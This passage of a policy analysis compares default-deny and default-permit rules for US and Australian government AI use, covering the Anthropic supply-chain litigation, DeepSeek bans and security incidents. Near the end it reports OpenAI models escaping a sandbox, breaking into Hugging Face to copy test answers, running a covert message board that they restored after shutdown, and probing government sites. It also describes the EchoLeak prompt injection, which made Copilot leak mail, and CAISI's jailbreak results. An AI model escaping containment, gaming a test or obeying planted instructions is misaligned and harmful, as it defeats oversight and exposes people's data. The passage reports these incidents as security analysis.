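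The Department of the Interior also tried to change how its managers think about blame. It describes a natural tension between safety and faster adoption, asks managers to state whether an action minimizes a risk or accepts it, and suggests exploring rewards for "responsible risk acceptance". These measures directly address the incentive that makes officials refuse under default deny. The department's Chief AI Officer is both risk reviewer and "lead GenAI advocate".

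Funding may also have been a factor. Interior had reported no generative AI uses in 2023, and its officials told GAO that they lacked funding for the projects they wanted. Letting staff use free public tools is about the cheapest way to increase use, though Interior doesn't give cost as a reason.

White House pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the Department of Energy was under the same instructions and kept approving tools one at a time. Energy holds nuclear secrets, so its staff can do far more damage by pasting the wrong material into a chatbot.

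### Approved alternatives

The early bans offered staff no substitute. In August 2025 GSA launched one, USAi, which its *AI in Action* (2025) describes as the government's first shared platform for experimenting with AI models. Participating agencies can compare models from different vendors side by side, with no up-front cost and without exposing sensitive data, and can track staff use on dashboards. GSA's own employees, who needed a request form to use a chatbot in 2023, can now use the USAi chatbot for drafting, summarizing notes and writing first versions of code.

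USAi also fills part of the gap that FedRAMP leaves, because GSA looks at how the models behave. Before adding a model, GSA would check whether it produces hate speech, how accurate it is, and how testers had tried to break it, an agency official said (News From The States). GSA did not explain how the platform would affect FedRAMP. For its own projects, GSA assigns each proposed use a steward from its AI safety team, who must summarize the proposal in their own words for the rest of the team (GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan*). This makes it harder to pass along a vendor's description unread.

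GSA also negotiates prices for the whole government, as it did in its discount agreement with OpenAI. A discount removes cost as a reason to refuse a tool, but the tool still needs an ATO.

Approved chatbots make default deny easier to live with. If a benefits office blocks every public chatbot and supplies nothing, its caseworkers can't use AI without breaking the rule. If it gives them an approved chatbot, they lose only whatever advantages the public ones have over it. Approved chatbots also weaken the case for a rule like Interior's, since the main benefit of letting staff use personal accounts is access, and an approved tool provides that and can also be used with sensitive files.

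This depends on the approved tool being good enough and arriving on time. Officials at three agencies, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP, told GAO that waiting for FedRAMP authorizations had delayed their purchases of commercial AI. If the approved chatbot falls well behind the public ones, staff again have a reason to use those instead. A shared platform also concentrates the decision in GSA, so if GSA is slow to add a model, every agency that relies on USAi gets it late.

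### What the agencies reported using

GAO found that generative AI uses in the inventories of 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Total AI uses at those agencies rose from 571 to 1,110 in the same period. About 61 percent of the generative uses supported internal work such as writing and finding information, 15 percent were in government services, and 9 percent were in health and medicine.

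The growth is smaller in practice, because 84 of the 282 uses were still only a documented need and another 75 were in purchase or development. The remaining 123 included uses that were in testing, in operation or already retired. Brookings cautions that agencies report their own uses and that some offices don't know what to include. An inventory also counts projects rather than users, so an agency-wide chatbot can appear as one entry.

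Still, the increase came before M-25-21 and USAi, when many agencies were restricting public chatbots. So default deny for public tools evidently didn't stop agencies from starting their own projects. GSA blocked public chatbots in June 2023 and reported no generative AI uses that year, but it had some a year later.

GAO also asked officials at 12 agencies, including the Defense Department, what stood in their way.

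| Obstacle | Agencies naming it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Existing federal policy, such as privacy rules, may hinder generative AI or fail to account for it | 10 |
| Too few technical resources, such as computing power | 8 |
| Too little funding | 7 |
| Hiring and training people with the right skills | 6 |
| Keeping policies on acceptable use up to date | 6 |
| Biased or false output | 5 |
| Strict data security rules that may prevent some research | 5 |
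| Delays in getting FedRAMP authorizations | 3 |

Switching to default permit would remove few of these obstacles. An agency that lets its staff use any public chatbot still has to obey privacy law and still has no money for computing. But the difficulty of keeping policies current is a reason to prefer a rule like Interior's, which names no approved products and so doesn't go out of date when a company releases a new one. Six agencies cited this difficulty, including DHS, which has a list of four tools.

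### Unsanctioned use

The main practical objection to default deny rules is that staff ignore them. The evidence comes from surveys of public employees, which measure different things.

Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries in March 2025 for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026). Among the 950 Americans, 70 percent used generative AI at work, but only 32 percent reported that their organization had adopted AI. In the European Union, the figures were 65 percent and 19 percent. The researchers conclude that workers are driving the spread of generative AI more than their employers are.

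This gap does not measure rule-breaking, because an employer can allow ChatGPT without having "adopted" anything, as Interior's policy now roughly does. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, so they are probably keener on technology than most civil servants. The researchers did not weight the results to match the workforce. Only 19 percent of the American respondents, about 180 people, worked for the federal government, while 39 percent worked in education.

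Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* found that 34 percent of professionals use "AI tools their organization hasn't sanctioned, in ways it can't see". The figure for government professionals is about 27 percent, according to Butler's *Shadow AI in government* (2026). The Thomson Reuters survey covered 1,816 people in 62 countries in March and April 2026, in fields such as law, tax, audit and compliance, so its government respondents are not typical caseworkers. The lower government figure could mean that stricter rules deter some unsanctioned use, or that people under stricter rules are less willing to admit it.

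Butler argues that outright bans make unsanctioned use harder to see without ending it. That is plausible, but the survey figures don't test it, and Thomson Reuters has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells approved AI tools to professionals.

Only one of the surveys relates unsanctioned use to the tools employers supply. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) scored workplaces on "enablement", the extent to which staff have approved tools and technical support. In low-scoring workplaces, 64 percent of enthusiastic AI users used personal logins, and 70 percent used AI for work tasks without their manager's knowledge. According to its *Methodology*, Public First surveyed 3,335 public sector workers, about 300 in each of ten countries, through paid online panels in November and December 2025. Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored the project.

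Public First's description of enablement includes whether workers use workplace tools instead of personal ones. If personal logins lower a workplace's score, low-scoring workplaces will tend to have more of them, and the comparison is partly circular. The 70 percent figure is less open to this objection because hiding AI use from a manager is a different behavior. That figure is also some evidence that wrong refusals can go unnoticed.

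The same survey shows that lack of access does restrain some people. In low-scoring workplaces, a third of those who use AI in their personal lives never use it at work. Among American public servants who do use AI at work, 89 percent have some access through their organization, although that access includes publicly available tools.

The pattern is similar in Canada. According to KPMG's *Half of public servants turn to AI raising risks* (2025), only 22 percent of public sector organizations have adopted AI, and half of the staff who use it at work rely on publicly available tools. Here too, employers may allow these tools.

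Together, the surveys make it likely that a large minority of government staff use unapproved tools, partly because they lack approved ones. The surveys are much weaker evidence about bans, because none of these figures compares staff under a ban with similar staff who have permission. They therefore can't show how much unsanctioned use a rule like Interior's would prevent. Some of that use would become sanctioned under such a rule, with the same information going to the same companies.

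### Australia

In 2023 Australia's federal government had no government-wide position on staff use of chatbots. Its Home Affairs department blocked open access to ChatGPT and made exceptions for experiments case by case, according to iTnews' *Government's "interim" generative AI guide emphasises low-risk use cases*. Two years later the government reversed its advice. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* recommends "a default posture of enabling where appropriate" for public chatbots, partly because "restrictive policies drive significant shadow usage outside organisational oversight", though it gives no figures. It also argues that staff need hands-on experience to learn to use AI well.

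The permission covers information up to Australia's OFFICIAL level, which includes routine material that staff create for government business. Staff may not enter anything marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or higher, personal information, or other people's copyrighted work. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* also tells them to assume that anything they type could become public, and says that generative AI must not make final decisions on government advice or services.

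AI companies still face default deny. *OFFICIAL Information Use with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a security advisory that the Department of Home Affairs published on October 7, 2025, lets agencies give access only to products from providers the department has already cleared. These include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose ChatGPT the department had blocked in 2023. Before using any other provider, an agency must assess the risk of foreign ownership, control or influence. Agencies must also put each tool through their existing authorization process.

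The permission is given to agencies, not directly to staff. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) wanted more agencies to allow access but let each one decide, and staff must follow their own agency's policy first. *Not sensitive?*, by the law firm Mallesons, describes the change as a shift from caution to controlled access.

Australia lets staff enter more kinds of government information into chatbots than Interior does, but it is stricter about which companies' tools they may use. An Interior employee may use nearly any chatbot through a personal account but may not enter an internal draft. An Australian official whose agency has opened access may enter a routine internal document, but only into a tool from a cleared or assessed provider. Australia's rule lets staff do more useful work with public chatbots and spares them from judging whether a company is trustworthy, but it also sends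 more government information to private companies. Australia's guidance recommends technical safeguards such as upload blockers, warning screens and software that detects sensitive data leaving the network. Interior's policy has no equivalent list and relies mostly on the user.

IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* describes guidance from March and April 2026 in which Australia's Department of Finance decides which tools staff may use by the classification of the data, not by the task. Under such a rule, a caseworker could ask a public chatbot about eligibility regulations, and probably about an unrestricted internal procedure manual, but couldn't give it a claimant's file. The caseworker couldn't yet give the file to GovAI Chat, the government's own chatbot, either, because it also accepts only public and OFFICIAL information. GovAI Chat entered its second trial on July 27,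 2026.

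## Removing a named vendor or product

Default permit works only if officials can stop a tool that turns out to be risky. The Interior Department can issue guidance against a public chatbot, and an agency that dislikes an update to a certified service can withdraw the service's authorization to operate (ATO). Each step stops one product in one agency. Officials who want to keep out a whole company have three main legal tools, which differ in how much they must prove and whether the company gets to respond.

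### The legal tools

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets the head of any agency bar a technology supplier from that agency's contracts and subcontracts. As the D.C. Circuit explained in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the agency head must find in writing that national security requires the exclusion to reduce a supply chain risk and that no milder measure is reasonably available.

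Under the Act, a supply chain risk is the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, so as to spy on, deny, disrupt or manipulate its use. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond before the agency head decides whether to exclude it. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency can exclude the supplier first and give notice as soon as practicable. The supplier then has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, and no other court may review the exclusion.

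The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, also has its own, older power under section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. Congress created this power in 2010 because it feared that a globalized technology industry had exposed military networks to attack. Section 3252 covers only national security systems, and only the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them.

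The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the safeguards in section 3252. The secretary must consult procurement officials, make the same two written findings as under the 2018 Act, and tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Department regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Section 3252 doesn't require notice to the supplier, presumably, the court wrote, because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no due process rights.

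An agency can also decline to buy a product or prefer another vendor without a security finding, although ordinary competition rules apply and the Constitution limits punishing a contractor for its speech. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said the government can decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

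| | 2018 Act | Section 3252 | Declining to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any agency head | Defense secretary | Any agency |
| Finding | Exclusion is necessary, and nothing milder would do | The same, for a risk from an adversary | None about security |
| Evidence | Written determination | Written determination, intelligence risk assessment, report to Congress | Whatever ordinary buying rules require |
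| Notice to the company | Before the decision, unless urgent | The statute requires none, though the Constitution may | Usually none specific to risk |
| Court review | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days | Federal district court, in Anthropic's case | Limited |
| Reach | The agency's contracts and subcontracts | National security systems | One purchase |

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Before 2026, Anthropic had passed the usual default deny checks. US defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. The Defense Department had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude received FedRAMP High authorization. The next month Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million.

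Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target without a person deciding. In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

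Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that the military should be able to use what it buys for any lawful purpose, and on January 9, 2026 he ordered every AI contract to include "any lawful use" language. When he met Amodei on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department's other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

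Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

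Agencies began complying the same day, before anyone had made a written finding under either law. GSA suspended every Anthropic model on USAi, the shared platform for agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". On February 28 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied a request to authorize a Claude model. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on March 3, and DHS leaders called for firewall blocks.

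Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, then wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, and Hegseth made his formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." Later that week the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

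Hegseth had relied on both laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it filed both cases on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26 while the case went on. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. After that ruling, the government-wide ban remained on hold, but the Pentagon's own exclusion stayed in force. The department reconsidered the exclusion and reaffirmed it on June 3 (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

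### The California judgment

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process, and misused section 3252.

The free speech ruling rests largely on the government's statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written that the company's risk level rose partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin answered that the restrictions had been in place for two years without causing concern, and that officials first raised a supply chain risk after the dispute became public.

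Michael's main technical worry was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. A deployed model doesn't change on its own. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. By late March the government worried instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin noted that the department controls when it deploys a new version, so the risk was not urgent enough to justify skipping notice. She wrote that Anthropic could easily have cleared up officials' misunderstanding if they had asked first.

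Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a company's open position on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The record contained no discussion of milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was still negotiating the contract, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on private business with Anthropic.

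Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. It also lost one claim against five departments and agencies, including Veterans Affairs, because the evidence did not show they had made final decisions. Lin emphasized that the Defense Department remains free to choose another vendor.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

On September 25 a D.C. Circuit panel rejected Anthropic's challenge to the exclusion under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. He relied on three points:

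- Anthropic acknowledges that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks.
- Those restrictions had, more than once, stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
- A dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation then under way overseas, which left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

Katsas wrote that the department therefore "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He rejected the free speech claim because the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term the department considered essential, not on the company's support for AI regulation. He rejected the due process claim because the department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and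 the reasons for it, then let the company contest them. He concluded that the decision about how to balance the technology's risks belonged to the president and the secretary, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, Anthropic did not meet the Act's definition of supply chain risk. At the May hearing she had called the department's action a "spectacular overreach".

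### Why the courts disagreed

The courts reviewed different actions. Judge Lin reviewed the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on private business, which went far beyond what was needed to protect military systems. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the department's own exclusion of Claude, which was much easier to defend.

The definitions also differ. A domestic company that openly refuses a contract term is hard to describe as "an adversary", but it is certainly a "person", the 2018 Act's term. The Act also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product's design to deny its use, and a vendor that trains a model to refuse a task arguably does that. But the Act's list begins with sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests that Congress meant every item to involve bad intent.

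The judges also interpreted the same incidents differently. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Lin saw a routine problem, because the agency was using the wrong version, Anthropic worked promptly to fix it, and nobody at the CDC suspected malice. The D.C. Circuit treated such refusals as support for the finding of risk. The dispute over the military operation began when an Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude in a conversation with a software vendor. Lin stressed that Amodei had told the department, before it acted, that Anthropic had no objection, while Katsas emphasized the doubt the episode left.

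Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its restrictions. Such a requirement would be a serious concern for a commander, and Michael's account is the best evidence that the dispute was about operations as well as publicity. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms.

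Katsas has the stronger point about uncertainty. Tests before deployment can show how a model handles the tasks testers thought of, but no one can list everything it will refuse. However, this applies to every frontier model, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed only in refusing the contract term and in its public statements about it. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning therefore works only if a vendor's negotiating position counts as evidence about what its product will do.

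CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. In its October 13 petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

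The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it. Morse's reason is that the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. For now the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work. The California judgment stops other agencies from enforcing Trump's February order, but they may still choose a different vendor for lawful reasons.

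### What the removal showed about each default

The February order is the best test so far of how quickly the government can remove a frontier model. GSA removed Claude for every agency on USAi with one decision, and the removal was very quick. A shared platform therefore allows the fast removal that default permit needs, but it also lets an unlawful order take effect just as fast.

Default deny did not protect Anthropic either. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to authorize Claude, it used a security decision to carry out a political instruction. It said so, which gave Anthropic something to challenge. An official who never signs an ATO leaves no such evidence. Lin made a similar point about Hegseth's ban on private business with Anthropic, which the department could have enforced by quietly declining to renew contracts with companies that ignored it.

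Removal also burdened organizations outside the dispute. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members had to rework products that contained Claude. A benefits office that relied on Claude for its case summaries would have had to retest everything on another model, although Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence the Social Security Administration took part in the ban. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its own 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

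The Defense Department had weak grounds for fearing a poisoned future version of the model, because it approves each new version before using it. Civilian agencies have less protection, since FedRAMP's change rules generally don't require that approval. An agency worried about what a vendor might do to its model could remove most of the danger by requiring approval for new versions, which is much milder than banning the company.

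### Access to Mythos

While the courts considered whether Anthropic was a threat, other officials were asking for its newest model. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would deploy Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible collaboration, and Anthropic called the talks productive.

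Lin cited news reports from around that time that OMB was setting up protocols for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose exclusion of Anthropic was then in force. Lin took this as evidence that the government did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. But officials may distrust a company and still want the best available tool for finding flaws in their own networks.

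The White House gave agencies no general guidance on Mythos. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, gained access to it, while parts of the NSA lost access. In June, the Commerce Department's export controls took Mythos and Anthropic's Fable models off the market until the department ended the suspension. In about four months, federal officials had banned the company, sought its help and restricted its models, each time under a different authority. These actions gave authorizing officials conflicting evidence about whether the government considered Anthropic's models safe to use.

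### Bans on DeepSeek

Governments acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek with much less legal process. Soon after its R1 model became popular in January 2025, the US Navy told its personnel not to use it, and NASA blocked it. Texas banned it from state government devices, and Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems in early February.

Bans on DeepSeek mostly didn't need procurement law, because staff were using a free website or app that nobody had bought. An agency could simply add DeepSeek to its blocklist. The main concern was that DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the government has broad powers to demand it from companies. This concern is tied to national origin, but it is also about a specific harm, and no one has to show that the company intends it.

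The federal evaluation came months after the first bans. On September 30, 2025 CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models against four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its main security findings were these:

| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents following malicious instructions planted in their material | 12 times as likely, on average, for DeepSeek's most secure model | Baseline |
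| Answering overtly malicious requests after a common jailbreak, a prompt that defeats safeguards | 94 percent, for DeepSeek's most secure model | 8 percent |
| Repeating inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | About 4 times as often | Baseline |

The result on planted instructions is the most relevant to an agency. In CAISI's simulations, agents hijacked this way sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. A benefits office that shared claimants' files with such an agent would take the same risk.

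These results also apply where the original concern about data does not. DeepSeek releases its models for download, so an agency could run one on its own servers and send nothing to China, but the model would still follow planted instructions. The evidence is limited because CAISI is a US government body comparing American products with a foreign rival's, and because results for models from 2025 are weak evidence about their successors.

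### What counted as proof

| Decision | What officials pointed to | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, section 3252 | Public criticism, refusal of terms, possible tampering | Vendor conduct |
| Anthropic, 2018 Act, as the D.C. Circuit upheld it | Refusal of terms, tasks Claude had declined, doubt about a military operation | Vendor conduct and some model behavior |
| Early DeepSeek bans | Chinese ownership and data storage | National origin and data handling |
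| CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation | Measured failures under attack | Model behavior |

Only CAISI measured how a model behaves, and its evaluation did not bar anything. The officials who barred a product did so because of their opinion of its maker or where the maker was based. Officials can act on those reasons the day a model comes out, whereas testing takes time. That delay is why default permit tends to produce removals based on weak evidence about the model itself.

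The 2018 Act could support removing a product because of how it behaves. Its definition covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate how a product operates, which includes someone hiding instructions in a claimant's file to steer an agent. CAISI's finding about planted instructions arguably fits that definition better than a contract dispute does. But every frontier model follows planted instructions some of the time, and Congress did not specify how often a model must do so to justify removal.

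## Security incidents under each default

The officials who removed Claude and DeepSeek relied mostly on what they thought a vendor might do. Past security failures are better evidence about the two defaults. For each of four failures from 2023 to 2026, this section covers which default was in force, what failed, and what would have prevented it. Switching the default would not have prevented any of the four.

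### An upload under an exception to a ban

CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, blocks ChatGPT by default. Madhu Gottumukkala arrived in May 2025, became acting director, and soon asked the chief information officer's staff for special permission to use it. Other employees of DHS, CISA's parent department, could not open it at the time. Gottumukkala then put CISA contracting documents into the public version, according to a Politico article excerpted in ThreatBeat's *Trump’s acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files into a public version*. None were classified, but they included material marked "for official use only", the label for sensitive information not intended for public release.

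CISA's spokeswoman said that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited", according to MeriTalk's *CISA confirms acting director used ChatGPT under short term exception*. Gottumukkala reportedly last used the chatbot in mid-July, which conflicts with Politico's dates for the security warnings that the use triggered.

The ban worked for everyone it covered, and the failure came through the exception. Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked the agency for the reasons behind the approval, any guidance on its scope, a list of the documents, and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove them. The guidance matters most here because GSA's 2023 exceptions lifted the ban on the tool but kept the ban on entering nonpublic information. If CISA's exception worked the same way, Gottumukkala broke its terms;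 otherwise, the approval lifted both bans.

Default permit would not have prevented the upload. Interior's current rule lets any employee open a public chatbot but prohibits entering documents like these, so an employee there could make the same mistake without asking anyone. On a personal phone, there would probably be no warnings either. The exception at least left a record of who had asked for access, which gave DHS reviewers and a senator something to investigate. DHS moved Gottumukkala to a headquarters job in February 2026, which Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) called the latest shake-up at CISA. The move may have had several causes.

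Software that blocks uploads of files with standard markings would have had a good chance of stopping the upload, because the documents carried one. Australia's guidance on public chatbots recommends such blockers. An approved chatbot cleared for sensitive material would also have removed much of the reason to use the public one, but GSA did not open its shared platform, USAi, until August 2025.

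### A theft from an approved cloud

In summer 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group associated with China, broke into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service and read State Department mail. The group reached the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, R. Nicholas Burns, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. The breach did not involve AI, but a certified chatbot also keeps agency data on a company's servers, so the same kind of failure could expose what caseworkers type into it.

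The hackers used authentication tokens, which are digital proof that a user has already logged in. The tokens were signed with a Microsoft key, so the email service accepted them as genuine. An agency can require strong passwords and check every login and still be unable to stop someone who holds a valid-looking token from the provider.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a DHS panel that investigated major breaches, concluded that the 2023 Microsoft Exchange intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft and an inadequate security culture, according to the summary quoted in Schneier's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024). The board also found that Microsoft had given too little priority to security investment and risk management, according to Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked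 hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds*. It urged the company to publish its plans for reform.

Agencies must authorize a cloud service before they use it, so default deny was in force. Under default permit they would very likely have used the same email service, and the hackers would have read the same mail. A stricter review might have helped, but only if reviewers had examined how Microsoft protected its signing keys and had been willing to refuse a supplier that much of the government depended on.

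Despite its own reviewers' doubts, FedRAMP authorized Microsoft's GCC High months after the board published its findings on the breach. Tony Sager, a computer scientist who spent more than three decades at the National Security Agency, called the process "security theater" (Dudley and Burke, 2026, *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"*). FedRAMP 20x could catch a poorly secured key only if the company measures how it handles keys.

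### Hidden instructions in an approved assistant

The third failure is a flaw that researchers demonstrated, not a known theft of government data. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, can read an employee's email and any files the employee can open. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could make it leak that material by sending the employee an email. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper analyzing the flaw, calls it the first real-world case of its kind in a production system.

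The attack needed no password and no mistake by the employee. The hostile email contained text written for the assistant, which read it later when the employee asked an ordinary question. The assistant then put private information into its answer in a form that the employee's software sent out automatically. Microsoft had anticipated such attacks, but this one got past all the defenses it had built in, including a filter to detect planted instructions, another to remove outside links, and browser settings that blocked content from unapproved sites. Those browser settings are themselves a default deny rule, applied to web addresses.

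Any agency that used Copilot had presumably put it through the usual approval, so default deny was in force. The approval also made the flaw more serious because it let the assistant read an employee's whole mailbox. That access makes the assistant useful, but it also makes it dangerous when someone else can influence it. A public chatbot in a browser receives only what the employee pastes in, so a planted instruction could expose little. In a benefits office, a claimant's email could in principle have caused the assistant to reveal other claimants' records.

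Default permit would not have fixed this, because staff could still have connected the same assistant to the same mailbox. Narrower permissions would have limited the loss. An agency could stop the assistant from reading mail from strangers alongside private files, or block its answers from contacting any outside address. These are default deny rules for actions and data, and an authorizing official who approves or rejects the whole product doesn't necessarily set them.

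### The Hugging Face attack

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous system had broken into its servers and taken thousands of actions over a weekend. On July 21, OpenAI said that several of its models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. Both disclosures described the same event, as Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026) explained.

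OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had loosened their safeguards to measure their full ability. The models ran in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw in an internal system for storing software packages, one of the few services they could reach. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and copied solutions from a database. OpenAI believes the models were trying to pass the test, not to harm Hugging Face. Hugging Face found that the models had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no tampering with public models, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

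OpenAI had warning signs. According to its technical account of the incident, its agents had used the same package system to communicate with one another in May, and in early July they compromised it badly enough to cause an outage. Company engineers told security conferences in August that the agents had also built a message board to trade hacking methods and found a way to restore it after people shut it down. OpenAI attributes most of the attack to an unreleased research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller role.

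The sandbox applied an unusually strict default deny rule that barred every outside connection and left only a few internal services open. The flaw was in one of those services. Default permit, meaning an open internet connection, would have made the attack easier. A second, independent control, together with a serious response to what happened in May, might have stopped it. OpenAI similarly wrote that security controls must be robust and independent of one another. It also concluded that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the behavior. That is reassuring for agencies if it is right, but OpenAI is judging its own product, and these safeguards were not running during the attack.

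No agency's rule on adopting AI affected the attack. GPT-5.6 had reached federal customers on July 10, eleven days before OpenAI named its models as the source of the attack, but an agency that had refused the model would have been no safer. Hugging Face did not have to adopt the research model to be attacked by it. An ATO controls what an agency's own staff and systems may run, but it can't stop a model run by someone else from reaching the agency's network.

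In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. It found that the agents had read only public information and used no credentials, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). Five days later, researchers at Transluce and elsewhere described more cases. Agents had made rudimentary, failed attempts to hack a Department of Education civil rights data site and Canada's national archive, and had probed sites across several federal departments and five states. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) found no instance in which agents obtained nonpublic information.

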